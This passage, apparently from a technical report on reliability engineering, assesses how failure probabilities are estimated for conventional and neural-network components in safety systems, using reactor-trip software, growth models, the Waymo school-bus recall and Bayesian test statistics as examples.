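| The defect is in an algorithm (1,215 of 2,292 defects from code inspections) | 0.53 | 0.027 |
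| It survives two reviews that cover 80 percent of the triggers | 0.0017 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| It prevents the command | 0.22 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The full calculation adds the other seven defect types and five stages. If each stage had the same 0.05 and about a quarter of all defects prevented the command, the total would be roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Raising the average number of reviews from two to three would divide that total by about 25.

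### The reactor-trip demonstration

Bao and colleagues applied an earlier, five-stage version of BAHAMAS to the bistable processors of a digital reactor trip system. These processors compare plant readings with fixed limits and send a trip signal, calling for a shutdown, when a reading crosses one. They took the task lists from public documents on the APR-1400, a Korean reactor design, and caution that their results do not reflect the reactor's actual reliability. They estimated a mean probability of 2.077 × 10⁻⁴ that a processor fails to send a needed trip signal.

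That figure is easy to reproduce without a Bayesian network. The mean error probabilities of the five stages add up to 0.267. The review credit for the assumed quality is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, and roughly 31 percent of the surviving defects lead to a missing command. The product of these three numbers is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. Bao and colleagues also varied the inputs:

| Review quality | Low human error | Mean human error | High human error |
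|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ |
| High | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Excellent | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Human error changes the result by a factor of about four, whereas review quality changes it by a factor of almost 3,000. The researchers assumed the review quality for this case rather than measuring it. They used two reviews per task and 80 percent trigger coverage, reasoning that safety-critical software must have good reviews.

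The review formula therefore needs strong support but has little. Bao and colleagues chose an exponential curve because early improvements are easier than later ones, and because THERP's correction for a colleague who checks the work follows a similar curve. The 4 in the exponent seems to be left over from their version, which graded trigger coverage from 0 to 4. If the scale had run from 0 to 5, a complete review would remove 99.3 percent of the remaining defects under the formula instead of 98.2 percent, and the estimate after three such reviews would be twenty times lower.

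The formula also gives every complete review the same success rate. A defect that two reviewers have already missed is probably harder to see than average, so a third reviewer should catch fewer than 98 percent of them. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that another curve might fit better and that their uncertainty range doesn't account for this possibility. The range is therefore too narrow, and it omits uncertainty in the input that matters most.

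The result also depends on how the analyst divides the work into tasks. Because the method adds up the tasks' error probabilities, counting the six plans in the concept stage as one task gives a lower probability than listing them separately. If all nine tasks in that stage had equal error probabilities, merging the plans would cut the stage's figure by more than half, even though the work would be the same.

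An earlier application of the method to the same type of processor gave a similar total. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, report a probability of 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ that one processor fails alone, 2.320 × 10⁻⁵ that all processors in one division fail together, and 8.494 × 10⁻⁶ that all processors in all four divisions fail together. These sum to 1.87 × 10⁻⁴. The agreement suggests that the method is repeatable, but it does not confirm either estimate, because both rest on the same assumptions. The split between the three figures is doubtful because it implies that a software failure spreads to every division less than 5 percent of the time, yet identical programs that receive the same readings should all fail together. If they always did, the figure for all four divisions would be about 22 times higher.

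### What the number means

Shorthill and colleagues say that no existing human reliability method appears to have been made for software development, and they leave developing one to future research. Even with perfect human error data, BAHAMAS would have a more basic problem in the step from defects to failures.

BAHAMAS sets the probability that some input activates a defect to 1, so its output is the probability that a relevant defect exists. Taken literally, a result of 2 × 10⁻⁴ means that one in 5,000 such projects produces a processor that never sends the trip signal, and the rest produce processors that always send it. A single successful test would then prove that a processor does not have the defect. The calculation does not use the operational profile, so the same program gets the same result whether the plant's transients are mild or severe.

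Setting activation to 1 is cautious, since most defects stay dormant on most inputs, but the estimate of how many defects remain looks optimistic. The human error and review figures in the trip-system example imply that only about one program in 1,500 contains any defect. Bao and colleagues also describe a drone's pressure sensor in which testers found eight defects, despite its mature code and more than 10,000 hours of flight time. The sensor did not go through a nuclear development process, so the comparison is loose. The two errors act in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel out.

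For conventional software, BAHAMAS is still useful early in a project. It can show which stages have the most error-prone tasks and the least thorough reviews, and comparing stages requires less accuracy than estimating an absolute probability.

### Applying the method to a learned component

According to Zhang and colleagues, BAHAMAS is founded on the assumption that software failures originate in human errors during development. The EBR-II network sometimes missed its 10 °C criterion even on familiar transients, which could happen without anyone making a mistake, because a network fitted to a limited number of examples retains some error. If an analyst sets every human error probability to zero, BAHAMAS returns a failure probability of zero, even though the network would still sometimes miss the criterion.

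No training set covers every situation. If collecting too few examples counted as a human error, that error would therefore have a probability of 1 in every project and would not distinguish a good network from a bad one.

The review credit assumes that a competent reviewer can recognise a defect on seeing it. Reviewers can read the training program and inspect samples of the data, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no reviewer can identify a wrong weight by reading a table of them. The nine triggers for reading designs and code therefore do not apply to the weights. An analyst could still record two complete reviews of the training program, and the formula would then divide the failure probability by about 3,000, even if the reviews had corrected none of the network's errors.

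BAHAMAS also relies on historical data linking defect types to failure types. Its eight defect types do not include distribution shift, a wrong training objective or adversarial inputs. An analyst could classify a gap in the training data as an "algorithm" defect, but the proportions for that type come from ordinary programs, in which a programmer could find and correct the faulty lines.

Shorthill and colleagues state that a model's function comes from its training data and that its weights are hard to interpret. The conclusion that BAHAMAS breaks down for such a network is an inference from these two premises and the formulas.

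The strongest reason for that conclusion is how BAHAMAS handles the activation probability. A trained network almost certainly gives wrong answers on some inputs, so the probability that a flaw exists is close to 1 and doesn't help the analyst distinguish a good network from a bad one. The two differ in how often the plant produces those inputs (the activation probability) and how bad the errors are. BAHAMAS uses a constant for the activation probability and does not represent how bad the errors are.

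The method still applies to the conventional code around the network, such as the program that reads the sensors and converts the units. An analyst could legitimately enter a result of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for that code in the fault tree, as long as the network has a separate entry.

### Extending the method to data work

BAHAMAS could also cover errors in data, because people collect, label, clean and split data and make mistakes when they do. With the EBR-II data, for example, someone could have put near-copies of the same transient in both the training set and the test set, which would make the trained network look more accurate than it is. An analyst could take a list of data tasks from the ML FMEA and use it to add a data stage to the Bayesian network.

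This would catch real causes of failure that the present version misses. But the probabilities would still need a source, and THERP's default of 0.003 is no more relevant to labelling data than to writing code. The table outlines experiments that could provide measurements to replace the borrowed values. The sample sizes are rough estimates of how many are needed to observe about ten events, which gives a standard error of about a third of the estimated probability.

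| Quantity | Experiment | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability of a data task | Have a second team repeat finished tasks, and count the errors in the originals | 3,300 tasks, if the true value is 0.003 |
| Share of data errors that a review misses | Plant known errors in datasets, and count those that reviewers overlook | 550 planted errors, if a complete review misses 1.8 percent |
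| Effect of a surviving error | Train networks with and without it, and compare their failures on realistic demands | Many training runs for each type of error |

The first two experiments are laborious but straightforward, and the training runs are feasible for a small network with simulated data. However, comparing the trained networks' failures requires a way to measure failure probability. Engineers who can measure it for the experimental networks can also measure it for the one they intend to install, so they don't need to infer it from the development process. The experiments would be worth the effort only if their results carried over to new networks, so that a later project could skip the measurement. That seems doubtful, because the same labelling error could be harmless in a region with thousands of examples and serious in a region with five.

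Even a well-calibrated extension would count only the failures that result from mistakes. The failure probability of the whole component is roughly

$$p \approx p_{\text{code}} + p_{\text{data mistakes}} + p_{\text{residual}}$$

where the last term covers wrong outputs from a network that people trained correctly on correct data. For the EBR-II network, this residual is probably the largest of the three. Development records say little about its size, so an estimate has to come from running the network.

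### Process standards for AI

Standards bodies have extended the process approach to learned components without attaching failure probabilities to it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, contains guidance but no requirements, and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, they cannot. A small network with two inputs, such as the EBR-II one, would probably belong in Class II. The class indicates what kind of safety argument is possible, but two networks in the same class can have very different failure probabilities.

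ISO/PAS 8800, published in the same year for road vehicles, covers the whole life of an AI component. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage datasets as safety-relevant products with their own requirements, and monitor the component after release. They assemble the evidence into an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. That evidence can include measured error rates, but following the process does not itself produce an estimate of how often the component will fail.

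The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes closer to a numerical estimate. Under "learning assurance", its counterpart to DO-178C for trained models, applicants define the operating conditions the model is designed for, show that the data cover those conditions, and verify the trained model separately from the software that runs it. One objective is to provide generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data its developers used. Unlike an integrity level, such a bound describes the behaviour of the trained model itself. It normally applies to average error on inputs from the same distribution as the data, so an applicant still has to show that the distribution matches real flights and that the average does not hide rare, dangerous errors.

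## Estimates from source code and defect records

Once testers begin to run a program, an analyst has better evidence than the project plan, because the defects they find and the rate at which new discoveries decline are specific to that program. Reliability growth models make forecasts by fitting a curve to the cumulative number of defects found.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the best-known growth models in 1979. It treats a program as a stock of hidden defects that testing gradually uses up. Suppose the program starts with an expected $a$ defects, and each remaining defect has the same small chance $b$ of causing a failure in the next hour. If programmers fix each defect the first time it causes a failure, the expected number of failures after $t$ hours of testing is

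$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt})$$

The expected number of failures per hour at that point is $b$ times the number of defects left, or $ab\,e^{-bt}$.

For example, suppose testers of the EBR-II pump-control code find 63 defects in their first 100 hours and 23 in the next 100. The second number is 0.365 times the first. In the model this ratio equals $e^{-100b}$, so $b$ is about 0.01 per hour, and $a$ is $63/(1-0.365)$, or about 100.

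| Hours of testing | Defects found | Defects left | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 37 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 86 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 95 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 921 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The data end at 200 hours, so the last three rows are extrapolated. They are also sensitive to chance. If the testers had found 28 defects in the second hundred hours, the same calculation would forecast about 0.0005 failures per hour at 921 hours, five times the original forecast.

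The forecast also depends on four assumptions:

- Testers use the program the way the plant will use it, so that an hour of testing is worth an hour of operation.
- The program has a finite number of defects, and testers can tell them apart and count them.
- Every remaining defect is equally likely to appear next, independently of the others.
- Programmers fix each defect at once and add no new ones.

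Conventional software satisfies none of these conditions exactly. Testers look for unusual inputs, easy defects surface first, and some repairs introduce new defects. The model can still be useful for a large program with a long defect history, because a repair usually removes the defect.

### ORCAS

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory designed ORCAS (Orthogonal-Defect Classification for Assessing Software Reliability) to predict each class of unsafe control action separately. Unlike BAHAMAS, it needs a program to test and defect data.

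The defects come from white-box testing, in which testers read the code and choose inputs that exercise its branches, boundary values and many combinations of settings. Bao and colleagues require tests of single components, subsystems and the whole system, and check the tests against the triggers in IBM's classification. Analysts then sort each defect by how the programmers fixed it, regardless of what went wrong. For instance, a defect fixed by adding a missing condition is of the "checking" type.

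Next, analysts fit growth models to the finds. ORCAS uses five, including Goel–Okumoto, because no single curve suits every project. The result is $F(c)$, the probability per hour of a failure from defects of type $c$. A correlation table supplies the chance that a defect of each type leads to each class of unsafe control action, and the analyst combines the two:

$$P(\text{class}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{class} \mid c)\; F(c)$$

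For HBase, a database program with a long public defect history, Bao and colleagues calculate that needed information fails to arrive with a probability of 4.86 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

ORCAS uses a growth model only if the model's forecast of the total number of defects changes by no more than 10 percent from one period to the next. Well-made safety software often fails this test because it yields too few defects, and the recommendation is then to go back to BAHAMAS. ORCAS therefore works best on programs with many defects, which are the least like a reactor protection system.

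Testers ran 10,951 tests on the drone pressure sensor and found eight defects, too few to fit a growth curve. Bao and colleagues counted each test as one hour, so eight defects in 10,951 hours gave 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. (This is the total in their table, but their text gives 8.77 × 10⁻⁴.) Counting each test as one minute would make the rate sixty times higher. They also included defects for which they list a repair, although a repaired defect should cause no more failures. Their review of the testing is more informative. They found that the tests covered about 76 percent of the required conditions and included none for heavy load or changed configuration.

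### The correlation table

According to Shorthill and colleagues, a researcher built the 2024 version of the table by reading and classifying about 1,000 defect reports by hand, spending five to ten minutes on each. The stated uncertainties range from 12 to 291 percent of the value. The largest is for the chance that a "function" defect, one that needs a formal design change, makes a command stop too soon or last too long. That chance is given as 0.07 ± 0.20, a range that includes negative probabilities.

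Comparing this table with the 2022 version, which Bao and colleagues built from 605 reports, reveals a bigger problem.

| Defect type and its effect | 2022 table | 2024 table |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm defect: command given when not needed | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Algorithm defect: command at the wrong time | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Function defect: command given when not needed | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.06 |
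| Timing defect: command at the wrong time | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The ranges in the first three rows do not overlap. Shorthill and colleagues also print a second hand-made table, which puts the first value at 0.137. The stated uncertainties are therefore too small. For algorithm defects, the most common type, the choice of table can change an estimate of unneeded commands by a factor of four.

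More data might resolve this, so Shorthill and colleagues tried to automate the reading of defect reports. They used Lbl2Vec, a simple language model that places documents and keywords in the same space and assigns each document to the nearest topic. They trained it on 4,096 defect reports from the databases HBase, MongoDB and Cassandra. Two researchers classified 100 of these reports by unsafe control action and agreed on 85. Words that recurred in those 85 became the keywords for each class, such as "wait", "lock" and "thread" for a command given at the wrong time.

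The model matched the researchers on 66 of the 85 reports, but this is a weak test because the keywords came from the same reports. The counts for the full set are also inconsistent. Shorthill and colleagues attribute 800 missing-command reports to checking defects, although the three databases contain only 407 checking defects in total.

An outside test used OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that steers a car using video from a dashboard camera. Of its 2,274 closed issue reports, 107 were labeled "bug". A researcher could assign 86 of these to a class of unsafe control action, and the model assigned the same class to 63. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. The model did well on missing and unneeded commands but matched the researcher's class on only two of the seven reports about commands of the wrong duration.

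### How many reports concern learned behaviour?

OpenPilot relies on a neural network to decide where to drive. Shorthill and colleagues sorted its reports into the same types as database defects: 63 algorithm, 14 function, 11 checking, 4 assignment, 2 timing and 13 other. None of these types is specific to wrong outputs from the network, so the number of such reports is unknown. This limits how useful the counts are for predicting failures of learned components.

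*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes another study of OpenPilot, in which Tang and colleagues sorted 235 bugs into five groups. Interfaces to particular car models accounted for 31.5 percent and planning and control code for 26 percent. Neural-network, hardware and display bugs made up the remaining 43 percent. If the 107 reports have a similar mix, roughly 46 at most concern the network, and the true number is probably much smaller.

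Other collections have a similar slant. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers 1,331 bugs in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware, but only bugs for which developers had merged a fix. If a system misjudged a pedestrian and nobody traced the error to a change in the repository, it would not appear. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Thung and colleagues classed 5.6 percent of 500 reports from three search and machine-learning libraries as data bugs.

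A disengagement occurs when a self-driving system hands over control or its test driver takes over. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) lists misjudging what other road users will do and detecting objects inaccurately among the five leading causes of disengagements. Developers usually give prediction and detection to learned components. Bug trackers, by contrast, mostly record what programmers could repair, so a correlation table built from them underrepresents the failures that matter most for a network.

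### Why the method fails for weights

More reports about networks would not rescue the method. A simple network with the two EBR-II inputs, coolant flow $Q$ and plenum temperature $T$, could compute its estimate as

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_{j} w_j\; g(u_j Q + v_j T + c_j)$$

where $g$ is a fixed function and training sets all the other constants. A short loop evaluates this expression with the same instructions for every input, so line coverage cannot distinguish a right estimate from a wrong one.

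Counting defects is no easier. Suppose the network reads 15 °C low whenever the flow is between 300 and 320 kilograms per second and the plenum is between 540 and 545 °C. An analyst could count this as one defect, or as one for every pair of flow and temperature readings in those ranges. A growth model needs a definite count, but this count depends on how finely the analyst divides the inputs.

ORCAS then requires a record of how the programmers fixed the defect. For conventional code, the fix identifies the defect type. When the network makes a wrong estimate, there is no faulty line of code to fix, so the programmers usually collect more examples and retrain it. Almost every report would therefore list retraining as the fix. With only one defect type in the table, ORCAS could not distinguish defects that cause late commands from those that cause missing ones.

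### Neuron coverage

Because line coverage is uninformative, researchers looked for a similar measure inside the network. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A neuron here is one term of the sum above, and its activation is the value of $g$.

The measure distinguishes between test sets with the same line coverage, and a neuron that no test activates may point to a kind of input that testers forgot. But the network's output depends on the combined values of all its neurons, so in a small network, two transients might activate every neuron and still leave most combinations of flow and temperature untested. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the output was correct.

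The experimental evidence is unfavourable to neuron coverage as a measure of test quality. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) took programs that search for inputs a network gets wrong and added a reward for higher neuron coverage. The resulting tests exposed fewer errors, and their inputs were less natural. Even if coverage correlated with the number of errors found, it would not give a failure probability, because covering 95 percent of the neurons does not mean that the network is right on 95 percent of demands.

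### Regressions after retraining

Retraining can change a network's output on any input, so it breaks the growth model's assumption that fixes add no new defects. Researchers call an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a negative flip.

Negative flips can occur even when average accuracy improves. Suppose retraining cut the EBR-II network's errors from 16 percent of time steps to 12 percent. The remaining errors might all be old ones, or they might all be new, in which case 12 percent of time steps would have gone from right to wrong. Engineers can find out how many are new only by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results one by one.

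Yan and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) and found negative flips even when the new model made fewer errors overall. Programmers' fixes carry a similar risk. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) cites one study in which fixes to neural-network programs introduced new bugs and vulnerabilities to adversarial inputs, and another in which fixes sometimes raised and sometimes lowered a model's robustness.

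Rerunning earlier tests on each new version catches negative flips only among the tested inputs, and testers may never have thought it worth recording a rare situation that the old version handled well.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. One software update had introduced the failure, and another was meant to remove it. Waymo explained the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

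Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with this release. The filing does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a trained model caused the change, but the case shows how updating one component can make an old rule in another component dangerous.

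Waymo recorded the first known event on 22 September, found the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. The fix changed the cars' priorities so that staying still for a school bus outranks moving out of the way, rather than restoring the old predictions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations.

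The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, kept recording violations after 17 November, so the fix had not removed every cause. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email to Waymo dated 24 November, cites 19 violations. Five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by mid-December Austin officials had identified at least three violations that occurred after the installation was complete. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

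By these counts, the cars committed 14 violations between the start of the school year in August and 5 November, and another 5 between late November and mid-January, a shorter period with two school holidays. With so few violations, an analyst can't distinguish a modest improvement from none. To calculate a probability per encounter, the analyst would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

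The violations also had more than one cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November fix could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. In Atlanta, schools counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and the faulty release did not cause any that happened before August.

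In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. The rate may not have risen, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and more time has passed since. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That would fit a later improvement, although police do not cite every violation.

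A Goel–Okumoto curve would have been misleading twice in this history. Before August, it would not have forecast a new kind of failure, because the model assumes that changes add no defects. After November, it would have counted this failure as removed. An analyst could fit a new curve after every release, but each curve would start with almost no data.

In 2026 Waymo recalled its software over another hazard, in which cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. In the formula for $p$, such a restriction lowers $P(x)$ for the dangerous inputs and leaves $f(x)$ unchanged, so it does not depend on a successful repair. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls in November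 2026, one of them over closed freeway lanes.

### What code analysis still covers

A neural network in a control system depends on conventional code, and defects in that code can be repaired by changing specific lines. Most of the drone sensor's eight defects were missing checks, such as checks for division by zero or out-of-range inputs. The program that prepares readings for a neural network can have the same faults.

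Preprocessing errors are easy to overlook because the result often looks plausible. Suppose the EBR-II network was trained on plenum temperatures rescaled so that 488 °C became 0 and 569 °C became 1, but a programmer at the plant used 480 °C as the lower limit. A reading of 540 °C would reach the network as if it were about 542.6 °C. Engineers can catch such errors by running the same recorded readings through the plant's program and the original training program. Any difference larger than rounding error points to a defect in the conventional code, and engineers do not need to know the true fuel temperature to find it.

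At the interfaces, testers can swap the two inputs, change their units or withhold one of them, and check that the program rejects the data. For timing, they can delay the plenum reading by a few seconds and check whether the program detects that it is out of date. Fallback logic, which takes over when a runtime monitor rejects the network's estimate, deserves particular attention because it seldom runs in normal operation. A defect there could stay hidden for years and then disable the backup when the plant needs it. Line and branch coverage are useful here because an untested branch in the fallback code is a gap in the evidence.

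## Estimates from testing and operating records

The most direct way to estimate a component's failure probability is to present it with demands, count the failures and divide by the number of demands. This black-box method requires no theory of how defects arise, so it applies equally to a relay, a conventional program and a neural network. The difficulty is that it takes a large number of demands.

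### What a clean record proves

Suppose the EBR-II network handles $n$ test transients without a failure. If it fails on each transient with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, engineers rule out any value of $p$ that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95 percent upper limit:

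$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. For a component that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about $3/t$ failures per hour after $t$ hours without a failure.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed | Duration in real time |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ below 10⁻² | 299 | 17 hours, at 200 seconds per transient |
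| $p$ below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 69 days |
| $p$ below 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 19 years |
| Rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

A simulator can run many transients at once, each faster than real time, so a laboratory could reach the first two rows easily and perhaps the third. An operating plant has too few transients to do the same. If a pump slows down once every ten years, one plant would need almost 3,000 years to accumulate 299 demands, and a hundred identical plants would need about 30 years.

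The 95 percent confidence level describes the test procedure. If engineers tested many components whose failure probability was exactly at the claimed limit, they would wrongly accept about one in twenty. This network does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of meeting the claim, because that chance also depends on how reliable the network was likely to be, given what was known before the test.

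The procedure also rejects many good components. A network with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ is ten times better than a claim of 10⁻⁴ requires, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 trials. One failure raises the upper limit to about $4.7/n$, so a test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Testers should choose the plan in advance, since extending a test only after a failure makes it easier for a bad component to pass.

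### The limits of testing alone

No test programme can reach the last row of the table. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument about systems such as aircraft flight controls. Its example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, or about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

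Reliability growth models do not shorten the required testing time enough. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the experiment's six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

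One of Butler and Finelli's calculations is more encouraging for reactors, because the required testing also depends on how often a system receives an input in service. The test takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second, but about 16 months for one that receives a single input per day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because they were concerned with real-time control. A function that a plant needs once in ten years would need even fewer tests, although simulating a whole transient usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

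Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An assessor who starts with no opinion about a failure rate, and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, should give only even odds to another $t$ hours without one. A year without a failure therefore gives roughly even odds of another such year, whereas a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in 114,000 years on average. To conclude from a few thousand hours of testing that the rate is 10⁻⁹, the assessor must have believed it almost as strongly before the tests. They found no other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar systems, that could justify so strong a belief.

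*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, even though it acknowledges elsewhere that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing cannot establish the rates that avionics requires, but questions whether software needs to be that reliable. The network in the illustrative fault tree does not need to be, because a $p$ of 0.01 keeps fuel damage to about 10⁻⁷ per year, and 299 trials without a failure are enough to support that value of $p$.

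### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of trials needed. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must supply a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of $p$. Few experts could defend such a distribution in detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) instead starts from a single claim by an expert about a failure probability.

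If an expert's only claim is 90 percent confidence that $p$ is below 10⁻⁴, $p$ could still be as high as 1 with the remaining 10 percent probability. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be about 0.1, a thousand times the claimed bound.

Test results can rule out most of that bad case. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives after the test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive the result for several kinds of evidence. In the simplest, the assessor has confidence $a$ that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to claim a looser bound, $b$. The least favourable prior puts probability $a$ at exactly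 $\varepsilon$, where a good component is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above $b$, where the claim is barely false and a clean record is still fairly likely. After $n$ clean trials, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is

$$C = \frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the assessor of the EBR-II network wants 95 percent confidence that $p$ is at most 10⁻³.

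| Confidence before the test that $p$ is at most 10⁻⁴ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure bound requires 2,995 trials for the same limit, though its 95 percent means something different. An assessor who is initially 90 percent confident that the system meets the limit saves more than two-thirds of those trials, and one who is 50 percent confident saves none. One who is already 95 percent confident needs no trials, because the initial belief implies the claim. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from the assessor's initial confidence, which someone has to justify, and development records offer weak support for it when the component is learned. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) similarly concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world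 driving when validating automated vehicles.

A single failure sharply lowers the confidence that this method guarantees. Suppose the network fails on the next trial after 830 clean ones, and the assessor has grounds to say that $p$ cannot be smaller than 10⁻⁵. The guaranteed confidence drops from 95 to 17 percent, and restoring it takes about 5,400 clean trials in total. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good network never fails, the confidence drops to zero and stays there, because under the least favourable prior one failure proves that the network is bad. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) likewise finds priors under which no amount of failure-free operation can restore a claim after one failure.

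Leaving out details of a failure can make a record look better than it is. The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad consider can intervene when it should not or fail to intervene when it should. In one of their cases, a single failure follows about 900 billion clean trials. If the record gives the type of failure, the assessor needs about 10¹³ more clean trials to recover the lost confidence, but the calculated number is about a thousandth of that if the type is left out. An assessor who knows the type has to consider that a good monitor might almost never make that error, which makes the failure stronger evidence of a bad monitor. The calculation without types cannot account for this possibility, so its result is not conservative.

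### When a trial counts

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, that demands come from the operational profile, that someone can recognise a failure, and that the component does not change. Real test programmes can violate any of these conditions.

Consecutive time steps are not separate trials. A set of 100 clean EBR-II transients contains 200,000 time steps, and an analyst who counted each step as a trial would report an upper limit of 0.000015. The correct limit is 0.03 per transient, so using the smaller number in the fault tree would understate the limit by a factor of 2,000. The smaller number is also not a valid limit on the share of wrong steps. If 3 percent of transients contain a run of 500 wrong steps, then 0.75 percent of all steps are wrong, which is 500 times the reported limit.

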